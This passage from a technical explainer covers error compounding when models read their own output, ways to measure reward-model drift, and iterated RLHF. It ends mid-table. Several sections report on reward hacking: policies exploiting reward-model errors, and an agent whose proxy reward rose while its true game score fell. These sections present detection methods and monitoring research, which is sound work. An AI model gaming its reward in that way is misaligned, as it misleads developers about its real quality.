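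None of this work uses human comparisons or a reward model. The work shows that a learner's reading its own output can be disastrous or harmless, depending on whether mistakes can be undone, and that the number of steps alone determines little about the outcome.

### Layers that correct and layers that amplify

A small model, offered only as an illustration, shows why recovery matters so much. Suppose each layer of a task adds a fixed amount of shift ε to its output, and passes on the shift in its input multiplied by a number L. Leaves read the original text, so their inputs have no shift. At height h, the shift in the input is

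ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1))

With ε at 0.05, in arbitrary units, this gives:

| Height | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 51 |

If L is less than 1, each layer partly corrects the shift it receives. The shift levels off at ε / (1 − L), which is 0.1 in the first column, so it is hardly larger at the hundredth layer than at the fifth. If L equals 1, every layer adds the same amount. If L is greater than 1, each layer amplifies the shift it receives, so the shift grows exponentially.

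A summariser could plausibly reduce or amplify the shift. It might turn an oddly worded summary into ordinary prose, which would reduce the shift in style. It might also generate a false explanation for a false statement in its input, passing two false statements to the next layer. L could therefore be below 1 for style and above 1 for facts in the same model. L may also change from one layer to the next.

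Shallow trees also make L hard to estimate. At height 3, the shift is 0.14 for L = 0.9 and 0.17 for L = 1.1, a difference that noisy human ratings could easily hide. After 100 layers, the shifts would be 0.5 and about 6,900. Even a careful measurement at the heights in the book study might therefore not have shown how the shift would grow in a much deeper task.

### Language models that read their own mistakes

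Sinha and colleagues tested the two explanations directly on language models, using a task in which every step is easy. The model receives a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. It does not need to plan or know facts, because the prompt provides both the dictionary and the next word.

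The researchers used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having given only correct totals. If the error rate were constant, a 50% chance of getting all 15 turns right would mean an accuracy of about 95% per turn, noticeably lower than the models' near-perfect accuracy on the first turn.

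To test whether accuracy per turn really fell, Sinha and colleagues scored each update on its own, whether or not the total it started from was correct. If the model has wrongly reported 40 when the total is 50, and the next word is worth 7, then 47 counts as a correct update. An old mistake therefore does not count again. The score still fell as the number of turns grew, which means that the model was making new mistakes more often.

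Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer, which can make a model less accurate whatever the text contains, or because the conversation was filling up with the model's own mistakes, or both. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

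Both causes lowered accuracy. With a perfect history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which only the length of the conversation can explain. As the share of wrong answers in the history increased, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Since the number of turns was the same each time, the wrong answers must have caused the additional drop. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*.

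Larger models handled longer tasks much better. With an error-free history, three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. But their accuracy still fell as the researchers put more errors into the history. In one caption, the researchers say that self-conditioning increases with model size, but in the main text they claim only that size does not remove it.

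We can connect this to the layer model with another illustration. Suppose the error rate is e₀ with a perfect history and rises by c times the share of earlier answers that were wrong. Over a long task the error rate then settles at

e₀ / (1 − c)

If e₀ is 1%, the long-run error rate is 2% for c = 0.5 and 10% for c = 0.9. Here c plays the same role as L. Making a model larger could greatly reduce e₀ without changing c, which would fit what Sinha and colleagues saw. The model would make far fewer mistakes, but each one would still make the next more likely.

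Self-conditioning is a clear case of a model doing worse because of its own earlier output, but the cause may not be that this output is unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict text continues the pattern in its context, so a history full of wrong answers makes another wrong answer likely. On this explanation, the model may be familiar with such input as text in which mistakes occur. Training on more histories of that kind might then make things worse, if more mistakes followed in the training text.

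### Why thinking models ignored their earlier mistakes

Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out their reasoning before each answer, did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the task right, which may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern. The set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned afresh at each turn. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it did not refer to the earlier answers.

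Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still made more mistakes after a history containing errors. Asking Gemma3 models to check their earlier answers helped in the early turns, but the checks soon filled the context window and accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved when asked to do the same, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Deleting older turns helped the model keep going for longer, since fewer of its past mistakes remained in its context. This works for a running total because the model needs only the last total. It may not work for a novel, where a detail from the first chapter may matter in the last.

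There is a more general reason to be careful about applying the result for thinking models to summarisation. All the words the model had to look up were still in the conversation, so it could redo the whole sum instead of relying on its earlier answers. The higher tasks in the book study contained only summaries, so the model could not go back to the original text.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in more realistic tasks. They read annotated records of agents' failed attempts and estimated how often an agent kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. This happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shopping site) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures depend on the researchers' judgement, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because it never knew how to do the task, so the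 figures are less informative than the experiment with planted errors.

The study trained no models. Some of those it tested had been through reinforcement learning before release, but the thinking and non-thinking models differ in several ways, so comparing them provides little evidence about training on human comparisons in particular.

### Different parts of a long task fail differently

A single error rate can hide differences between the parts of a task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time. For each record, the model had to write a counter, copy a code, add two numbers and copy a random token. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's own answers stayed in the conversation. Serval scored each part of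 the task separately and did 20 runs on each of two machines.

On the first machine, the chance of a first mistake in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Errors in copying codes and adding numbers stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, although the data do not rule out a moderate increase.

Much of the rise in errors on duplicates has a simpler explanation than growing input shift. Some repeats came 150 or 300 records after the original, and these could occur only late in the ledger. When the original was 5 or 40 records back, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it, so matching at these distances did not get harder. The model also reported new codes as duplicates more often after step 200, when it had many more codes to confuse them with. It did so once in 3,860 opportunities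 before that step and 39 times in 3,740 after it.

Serval also looked at only the steps where the model had not yet made a mistake, which removes self-conditioning. Duplicate errors still became more common, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Five errors are weak evidence, but they suggest that a task can get harder with depth for reasons unrelated to the quality of the model's earlier output.

In a further experiment, Serval changed one of the model's answers so that the counter in the history was ten too high. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number, and it was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. This is consistent with L = 1, where the model neither corrects an inherited error nor adds to it. However, the model's instructions were to carry the counter forward, so in a sense it was following them.

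A reminder of the true number before each later message corrected the counter within two steps in every run. A single reminder was much less reliable. Serval tested it while inserting a block of irrelevant text before each message, which often broke the counter even without a planted error. (The model did not write these blocks, so they are not auto-induced shift.) In 8 of the 15 runs where the counter went wrong, one reminder corrected it for at least five steps, but 4 of those 8 later went wrong again. With a reminder before every message, the counter made no errors.

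These reminders came from a program that knew the right answer. A deployed agent would need its own trustworthy record, such as a file of completed steps. The study is also a preprint by one researcher. It tested one family of fairly small models on a very artificial task and involved no training.

The same question applies to conversations. Serval cites 2025 work by Laban and colleagues as evidence that models that take a wrong turn in a conversation do not recover. This resembles the planted counter error, but a conversation also contains the user's messages, so a fall in accuracy over several turns does not show that the model's own text caused it. Testing that would require keeping the user's messages fixed and changing only the model's earlier replies, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running total.

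### Compounding has not set a fixed limit

Language models may still be able to do long tasks despite p^t, because p can change. On the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in a single turn and searched for the largest number they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model could handle more than six. With thinking, GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude-4 Sonnet 432. If each addition were a separate step and any mistake made the final total wrong, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

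METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures performance on tasks closer to ordinary work. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, reports horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

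Under the constant-error formula, the error rate would have to fall by a factor of about five for the horizon to grow from 60 to 320 minutes, if the number of steps grows in proportion to the time a person needs. Sinha and colleagues point out that the horizon can keep growing exponentially even as the gains in accuracy per step get smaller. A model whose accuracy per step goes from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% doubles its horizon each time.

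METR's figures rule out a fixed limit at the task lengths earlier models could complete, but they are much weaker evidence about input shift. METR's tasks are not divided into equal steps, and an agent can often notice and fix a mistake, for example when a program it has written fails to run. A longer horizon could therefore come from fewer initial mistakes, better recovery, or both. In the layer model, halving ε would halve the shift at every height even if L stayed above 1, and performance would improve even though the shift still grew with depth.

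### Evidence from models trained on their own summaries

The book study is the only work discussed here that combines human comparisons with a deep task in which the model reads its own output. The closest recent work is the running-summary experiment by Jeong and colleagues. A claim from the first of 25 chunks has to last through 24 rewrites, so the chain is much deeper than the book tree.

Their results allow a rough check on how much errors compound. If each rewrite made 1% of the claims it carried over false, and the claims in the final summary came evenly from all 25 chunks, about 11% of those claims would be false. Only 2% to 3% of the claims made by the models trained with reinforcement learning lacked support in the papers, so each rewrite seems to have corrupted well under 1% of the claims it carried over. But the models may have dropped older claims before later rewrites could corrupt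 them, which would lower the share of unsupported claims without making the summaries more useful.

The untrained model did equally well on this measure, so the result is not evidence that reinforcement learning kept errors from accumulating. It does show that a language model can read its own summaries many times without filling them with false claims. The model trained on prepared summaries did much worse, which fits the imitation-learning argument.

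Reinforcement learning on the policy's own summaries makes the training inputs more like those the policy will later receive, as the more favourable uTε bound of Ross and colleagues requires. But that bound also assumes an expert whose judgement stays reliable in every state the learner reaches. In RLHF, the reward model replaces the expert during training, and its scores may become less accurate as height increases. None of these experiments measured a reward model's accuracy at each layer.

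## How to measure the shift

Measuring a reward model's accuracy at each layer requires fresh labels from that layer. Labels are expensive, so developers usually start with quantities they can compute without them.

### Distance from the reference policy

Tracking the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy takes little extra compute because training already calculates the required probabilities. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, practitioners watch its curve during training, and a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. A small value doesn't mean the reward model still scores responses correctly, because keeping the divergence small limits the reward model's errors only indirectly.

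The plotted value is itself an estimate from sampled responses. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three ways to calculate it. For a response y sampled from the current policy, let ρ = π_ref(y | x) / π(y | x). Each formula gives one number per response, and the estimate is the average:

- k₁ = −log ρ
- k₂ = ½ (log ρ)²
- k₃ = (ρ − 1) − log ρ

The estimator k₁ follows the definition of KL divergence, so it is right on average, but its individual values are often negative and vary widely. k₂ is never negative, but it is biased when the two policies differ greatly. k₃ is k₁ plus a term whose average is zero, so it is also right on average, and it is never negative.

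Schulman tested all three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of a single value was 20 times the true divergence for k₁ and 1.42 times for k₂ and k₃. When the true divergence was 0.5, k₂ was 25% too high on average, and k₃ was only slightly less variable than k₁. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports a similar trade-off, with k₂ having a lower error than k₁ in small samples but a higher error in large ones.

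All of these formulas can be badly wrong when some outputs are rare. In the earlier example, training raised one type of response from one in a million to 1%, a true divergence of 0.082 nats. A sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing none of this type. The k₁ estimate is then −0.010, which is impossible because a KL divergence can't be negative. The k₃ estimate is 0.00005, which is possible but also misses the change.

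k₃ has particular trouble with a type of response that has nearly *disappeared*. Suppose the reference policy writes it 10% of the time and the current policy only 0.01% of the time, so the true divergence is 0.105. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case k₃ gives 0.005. If one appears, its ρ is 1,000 and the estimate jumps to about 1.0. k₁ gives 0.105 without that response and 0.098 with it.

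Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found this problem in a real model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The divergence was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, k₁ averaged 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k₃ averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The fine-tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review that was far more likely under the original model, which made ρ very large. Amini and colleagues attribute k₃'s low average to numerical instability in computing ρ.

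Their alternative calculates the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response, instead of using only the sampled token. This reduced the standard deviation to 0.11. If the first token determined whether a response belonged to the one-in-a-million type, this method would measure the full 0.082 nats even in a sample with no such response. It would still miss any change that comes after an opening that was not sampled.

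A developer can also use these formulas to estimate input shift. In the book-summarisation tree, the inputs to a height-1 task are leaf summaries. The developer can estimate how far these inputs have shifted by adding up the summaries' log-ratios, with the older model that wrote the training inputs as the reference. The sum does not show whether the inputs are harder to summarise.

### Accuracy and calibration on current outputs

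A developer can test the reward model directly by sampling pairs of responses from the current policy, having people label which response in each pair they prefer, and counting how often the reward model gives that response the higher score. Lower accuracy on these pairs than on the old held-out pairs is a sign of output shift.

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) measured the shift by tracking a fixed reward model's accuracy on the current policy's responses during training. The preferences were simulated, on tasks where a known function or a larger model supplied the gold reward. Accuracy generally fell, at some points to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

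Accuracy can also fall because the pairs have become harder to judge. Huang and colleagues observed that responses to the same prompt grow more alike late in training, and that the reward model then gives them nearly identical scores. People would find such pairs hard to judge too. A developer can check for this by having two people label each pair. If the reward model's agreement with people falls from 72% to 60%, but people's agreement with each other falls from 77% to 65%, most of the drop probably comes from closer pairs. (These figures are invented.)

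Comparing only answers from the current policy can also hide the most important error. After strong optimisation in the five-caveat example, about 92% of such pairs contain two five-caveat answers. The reward model may rank these correctly against each other while overrating all of them. The developer therefore also needs pairs with one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy. The reward model scores the five-caveat answer two points higher than the other answer, which predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time. If people actually value it one point less than the other answer, they will choose it 27% of the time.

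Comparing a predicted percentage with an observed one tests *calibration*. A reward model is well calibrated if, in pairs where it predicts an 80% chance of winning, the favoured response wins about 80% of the time. Accuracy misses some calibration errors, because two reward models that favour the same responses are equally accurate even if one predicts 99% and the other 60%. The difference matters in training because a larger gap in reward between responses shifts the policy more strongly toward the favoured one.

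If the reward model learned from comparisons, this test works only on pairs of responses, because a single response's score has no fixed meaning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, also warn that a reward model's benchmark accuracy may not match its usefulness for selecting responses or for reinforcement learning.

A developer might hope to avoid fresh labels by reweighting the old ones. Ackermann and colleagues use this method, called importance weighting, to correct reward-model training, and the same weights can turn a held-out set into an estimate of current accuracy. Each old pair receives the weight

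w = [π(y_w | x) · π(y_l | x)] / [π_ref(y_w | x) · π_ref(y_l | x)]

where π_ref is the policy that wrote the old pairs. Pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write then count for more. The method assumes that people's preferences have not changed.

Importance weighting becomes less precise as the weights become more uneven. A set of n weighted pairs is worth roughly n / E[w²] unweighted ones. If training has raised one type of response from 50% to 90%, 10,000 old pairs are worth about 3,700. In the five-caveat example, where the share rises from 0.1% to 96%, the same 10,000 pairs are worth about a hundredth of one pair. Importance weighting can therefore measure a small shift without new labels, but a large shift requires them. Ackermann and colleagues describe ways to flatten the weights, which make the estimate less variable but introduce bias.

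### What an answer key makes possible

A developer can log the correct score beside the reward throughout training on tasks where that score is known. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports an early example with Atari games. The researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's reward from this model rose while its game score fell sharply.

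In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) applied this kind of logging to a language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 mathematics problems, using a reward model with about 26 billion parameters that estimated the probability that an answer was correct. They calibrated the reward model by fitting two parameters to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then kept those two parameters fixed. During training, the code also checked every answer against the answer key but did not use the result as a reward.

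Each run produced 256 logged answers at each of its 100 steps, or 25,600 in total. The researchers sorted the predictions into ten bins by probability and compared the average prediction in each bin with the share of answers that were correct. The average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is the expected calibration error. It was 0.074 for their reward model and 0.141 for a baseline judge. The baseline used the same underlying language model and calibration data, but took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-token predictions.

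The gap between the average reward and the true share of correct answers also stayed flat, between −0.04 and −0.06 for all 100 steps, so the average reward slightly understated the policy's accuracy. The baseline's gap was between −0.09 and −0.13. If the policy had been learning to exploit the reward model, we would expect the gap to rise.

Neither measure is enough on its own. A judge that gives every answer a 75% chance of being correct has no calibration error if 75% of the answers are correct, but it cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The average gap can hide errors that cancel out. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore also checked the ranking of the answers. A randomly chosen correct answer scored above a randomly chosen incorrect one 95.6% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the baseline.

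Calibration was worse in a separate run on 1,758 problems that the untrained policy mostly failed. The reward model gave an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the difference between these problems and the mixed-difficulty ones used for calibration. This shift had mainly an outside cause, because the developers had changed the prompts. A reward model can therefore stay calibrated as a policy changes and still lose its calibration on a different set of prompts.

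The evidence is also limited. The researchers work for the company that built the reward model, and they did only one run per reward, all on mathematics. The main run raised the policy's accuracy on a test set by less than five percentage points, so the policy may not have changed enough to expose the reward model's weaknesses.

The most serious limit on applying the method elsewhere is that it needs an answer key, and nobody has one for a book summary or for advice about a difficult conversation. A larger reward model can stand in for the key, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, but it can also make mistakes, so developers eventually have to ask people to judge responses to open-ended tasks.

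### Human comparisons at several checkpoints

To track quality over a whole run, a developer can save copies of the policy at intervals, called checkpoints, and have each one answer the same prompts. Labellers then compare these answers with a fixed set of baseline answers, without knowing which is which. The developer plots how often each checkpoint wins, and how often the reward model predicts it will win, against the checkpoint's divergence from the reference policy. The predicted curve rises above the measured one when the reward model starts to overrate the policy.

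Stiennon and colleagues provided an early template for this check in their 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts. They optimised policies to different degrees against an early version of their reward model and had labellers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers liked them less, although the reward model predicted more improvement. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

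This check can detect a loss of quality whatever its cause, but small losses require many labels. Suppose the true win rate against the baseline falls from 65% at one checkpoint to 60% at a later one. A developer needs about 1,470 comparisons per checkpoint, or about 2,900 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. Comparing the two checkpoints directly requires fewer labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the earlier one should win about 55% of the time, and about 700 comparisons are enough to distinguish this from an even split. The fixed baseline is still useful for plotting the whole win-rate curve and finding which checkpoints to compare.

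This test easily misses rare failures. If a type of failure makes up 1% of outputs, a sample of 400 responses will contain only about four examples, which will hardly affect the win rate even if all four are terrible. Labellers can also miss errors that take expertise or time to find. Their standards may change between rounds, which would look like a change in the policy. Mixing some old pairs into each new batch lets the developer check whether labellers still make the same choices.

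The win rate also doesn't show why quality has fallen. In a one-step task, comparing it with the reward model's prediction helps identify the cause. If the reward model predicted the fall, training has probably become unstable. If it predicted an improvement, it is overrating the new responses. In a deep task, a change in the inputs may also have contributed.

### Warning signs that need no new labels

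Casper and colleagues note that overoptimisation is hard to detect during training without labelled data from the regions the policy is exploring. They suggest tracking the KL divergence and how much several reward models disagree.

A developer can train five reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different random starting point, and have each one score the current policy's responses. Subtracting each model's score for a common baseline response makes the scores comparable. If the adjusted scores are close together on old responses but spread out on new ones, the labels probably do not determine how to score the new kind of response.

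Agreement is much weaker evidence. We can write the score from reward model i as

rᵢ = g + s + eᵢ

where g is the gold reward, s is an error that all the models share, and eᵢ is an error specific to model i. Disagreement measures only the spread of the eᵢ. Suppose all five models learned from the same data that caveats are good, and they give five-caveat answers leads of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 points. The models agree closely, but all of them are wrong. Averaging the five scores divides the variance of the individual errors by five, if these are independent, and leaves s unchanged.

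*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data could score a trained policy's responses very differently, so disagreement can signal a shift. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members sometimes made similar errors. A developer monitoring disagreement would get no warning in those cases.

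A narrowing spread in a single reward model's scores is another possible sign of the shift. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that a reward model tends to distinguish less clearly between responses after the policy shifts. But the spread also narrows when the responses become more alike, as Huang and colleagues observed. A narrowing spread is therefore more worrying if the responses still differ in content.

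*Hidden states*, the lists of numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output, offer a way to look for unfamiliar responses. A developer records the hidden states for a large set of responses from the reference policy and then measures how far new responses fall from them. A common measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where h is the hidden state of the new response, μ is the average over the old responses, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. With only one number, D² is the squared distance from the average in standard deviations. A response three standard deviations away would score 9.

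Large models make the shift harder to measure. If the numbers in a hidden state are normally distributed, a state with 4,096 of them has an expected D² of 4,096 for an ordinary response. The developer also needs more than 4,096 old responses to invert Σ. Unusual values in a few important numbers can be hard to detect because ordinary variation in the thousands of others also adds to D².

In 2024, Miao and colleagues introduced InfoRM, a reward model trained to compress its hidden state so that it keeps mainly the information that helps predict preferences. They found that overoptimised responses often appeared as outliers in this compressed space, and proposed an index of how far the responses had separated from earlier ones. In follow-up work in 2025, they used the Mahalanobis distance from the supervised model's responses. A developer would still have to check that outliers correlate with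 overoptimisation for a new reward model and a new task.

Huang and colleagues provide some indirect support for using hidden states. In the deeper layers of a policy, pairs of responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than pairs with different labels. Pairs with more similar hidden states also received more similar rewards. Huang and colleagues used this information to update the reward model, but did not test whether it could identify bad responses.

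An outlier is an unfamiliar response, and it may be a better one. The policy can also exploit the reward model's error about a common kind of response, such as long answers, without producing any outliers. Developers should therefore have people judge some unflagged responses too, because they cannot estimate how many failures the detector misses from flagged responses alone.

### A test that isolates input shift

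None of these measurements separates input shift from poor inputs. A developer can tell them apart by freezing the policy and changing only its inputs, as Sinha and colleagues did when they replaced a model's earlier answers.

For a height-1 task in the book study, the test could work as follows:

1. Choose a stretch of a book that the tree divides into about ten passages.
2. Collect three sets of summaries of these passages, written by a person, by the older model that wrote the training inputs, and by the current model.
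3. Have labellers compare each set with the book and rate its accuracy, coverage and clarity. Keep sets of similar length and match them by rating.
4. Give each set to the same frozen policy, with the same instructions, to produce a height-1 summary.
5. Have other labellers rate the height-1 summaries without knowing who wrote the inputs.

The following ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, are **invented** to show how to read the results. Each figure is the average rating of the height-1 summaries:

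| Who wrote the inputs | Inputs rated 3 | Inputs rated 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Current model | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Person | 3.7 | 4.7 |

Better inputs raise the rating by one point, whoever wrote them. For inputs of equal quality, the policy does 0.4 points worse with the current model's summaries than with the older model's, which is the estimated effect of input shift. The policy also does worse with the person's summaries, which suggests that it has trouble with unfamiliar inputs in general. If only the current model's summaries had caused a drop, we would look for something specific to that model's writing.

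A comparison without matching could miss the cost entirely. Suppose 40% of the older model's input sets are rated 5 and the rest are rated 3, while training has raised the share rated 5 to 80% for the current model. The average height-1 ratings are then

older model's inputs: 0.4 × 5.0 + 0.6 × 4.0 = 4.4

current model's inputs: 0.8 × 4.6 + 0.2 × 3.6 = 4.4

Better inputs add 0.4 points and unfamiliarity takes away 0.4, so nothing seems to have changed. Wu and colleagues saw height-1 ratings rise after more training on leaves, but that rise could hide a similar loss from unfamiliarity.

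If the inputs were poor but there was no shift, the first two rows of the table would instead be the same, at 4.0 and 5.0. If the share of inputs rated 5 fell from 40% to 30%, the average rating would drop from 4.4 to 4.3, but matching for quality would remove the difference.

The matching is the test's weak point, because two sets with the same rating can still differ in ways that labellers did not notice. For example, the current model might leave out minor characters who become important in the height-1 summary. A stricter version would rewrite the current model's summaries in the older model's style and check that no facts changed. If the ratings then recovered, unfamiliar style would be the likely cause of the drop.

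The developer can use the same inputs to test the reward model. The frozen policy writes two summaries of each set, people choose the one they prefer, and the developer calculates the reward model's accuracy separately for each author of the inputs. Lower accuracy on the current model's inputs would suggest that input shift affects the reward model as well. As before, the developer would need to check that people did not also find these pairs harder to judge.

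Repeating the test at every height would show whether the loss in quality grows higher up the tree, but the test needs many more books near the top. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 (another invented figure), detecting a difference of 0.4 points takes about 140 tasks per author. An average book has about 20 tasks at height 1, so seven books would be enough, though the test would need somewhat more if tasks from the same book give similar results. At height 3, each book has only one task, so the test would need 140 books. Labellers would also have to read each book to match the inputs for accuracy, and 140 books is more than three times as many as Wu and colleagues used to evaluate complete summaries.

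### Ratings at each height and for the whole task

A developer needs ratings at every level to find where a process goes wrong, because different failures can produce the same final result. In the earlier illustration, a system that preserved 90% of statements at each of four levels got about 66% right in the final summary. A system that preserved 97% at each of the first three levels and 72% at the last would also get about 66% right. Input shift might explain the second system's drop at the last level, while the first system would need improvement at every level.

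However, ratings at each height cannot replace a rating of the whole task. Labellers who see only a task's direct input would miss errors inherited from earlier summaries, such as the false marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*, and themes those summaries left out. Only someone who knows the book can find these faults in the final summary.

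## Collecting new labels on the current model's outputs

Human labels on the policy's latest responses can do more than measure output shift. A developer can also train the reward model on them, so that it learns to score the kinds of response the policy now writes. *Iterated RLHF* does this in repeated rounds:

1. The latest policy writes pairs of responses, and labellers choose the better one in each pair.
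2. The developer retrains the reward model on these comparisons, often together with the old ones.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy against the new reward model, and the next round starts with that policy's responses.

Wu and colleagues already used several rounds of labelling and training in their 2021 book study. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic regularly retrained their reward models on fresh comparisons. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), they had too little data on high-scoring responses and wanted to make the models more robust and better calibrated. Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama 2 chat models similarly explained that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy's outputs change, so Meta collected new comparisons on the latest model before each round of training.

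### How a round corrects an error and allows another

In the five-caveat example, about two in 1,000 random pairs of the reference policy's responses contain one five-caveat answer and one ordinary one. After optimisation at β = 0.2, about 77 in 1,000 do. If labellers usually prefer the ordinary answer, the new labels provide good evidence for retraining the reward model to give five-caveat answers a lower score.

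Only the mixed pairs provide this evidence. The Bradley-Terry model uses differences between scores, so a comparison of two five-caveat answers can't show that both scores are too high. If training had continued until 99.99% of responses had five caveats, even 5,000 pairs would contain only about one mixed pair. Casper and colleagues warned about this problem. A developer can avoid it by pairing the current policy's responses with older ones.

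The next round of optimisation moves the policy again. The new reward model may no longer overrate caveats, but it may overrate something else that the policy rarely wrote when the labels were collected. Small changes in its scores can also change the policy a lot. At β = 0.2, increasing the lead of five-caveat answers from 1 point to 2 raises their share under the optimal policy from 13% to 96%.

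Wolf and colleagues connect this to research on predictions that change what they predict. In that field's terms, a reward model is *performatively stable* if optimising a policy against it and then retraining it on the policy's outputs leaves it unchanged. A theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a stable model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the data. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence.

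### An estimate of what more rounds add

Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of iteration. In that curve, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a single round that covers this distance has a gold reward of d · (α_RL − β_RL · log d). If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, their total is

k · (d/k) · (α_RL − β_RL · log(d/k)) = d · (α_RL − β_RL · log d) + β_RL · d · log k

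The last term is the gain from splitting the same distance into k rounds. It is about 0.69 · β_RL · d for two rounds and 1.39 · β_RL · d for four. In the earlier made-up example with α_RL at 1 and β_RL at 0.5, the gold reward from one round peaks at about 1.36, at a divergence of about 7 nats. Four rounds covering the same total distance would reach about 3.24.

The estimate rests on two assumptions:

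- **The constants stay the same.** α_RL and β_RL have the same values in every round.
- **Distances add up.** The distances covered in separate rounds sum to the total distance. Gao and colleagues base this on their finding that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so that its square root grows in proportion to the steps.

They tested neither assumption over several rounds. The formula must also fail for large k, because it predicts that the gain grows without limit as rounds get shorter. They expect it to fail below some minimum distance per round, but do not know what that distance is.

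The first assumption seems particularly doubtful. Under the formula, if each round runs to its own peak, the tenth adds as much gold reward as the first. A policy that has already improved probably has less left to gain, just as the larger policy in the same paper had less to gain. The formula also leaves the α_RL term unchanged, which on the paper's interpretation means that fresh labels do not reduce the losses from ordinary noise in the reward model.

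### Four rounds with simulated labellers

Wolf and colleagues were the first to study overoptimisation in iterated RLHF systematically. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, first fine-tuned on demonstrations from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and tools for simulating human feedback. Most proxy reward models had 70 million parameters, and some had 160 million.

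In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice and the gold model chose between the answers. The researchers trained a new proxy from the same starting checkpoint, then did 6,000 steps of proximal policy optimisation. They ran four rounds and repeated every configuration with eight random seeds, except one that had four. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions.

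The KL penalty was very weak. With β at 0.0001, a divergence of 200 nats reduced the policy's reward by only 0.02 points. The penalty therefore did little to prevent overoptimisation, which appeared in the first round. Beyond about 200 nats, the average gold reward fell sharply and became negative.

The researchers compared three sets of choices, with these results by the fourth round:

| What the developer chooses | Option | Result |
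|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | Latest round only | Much better than the first round |
| | A sample from all rounds, fixed in size | Slightly better than the latest round only |
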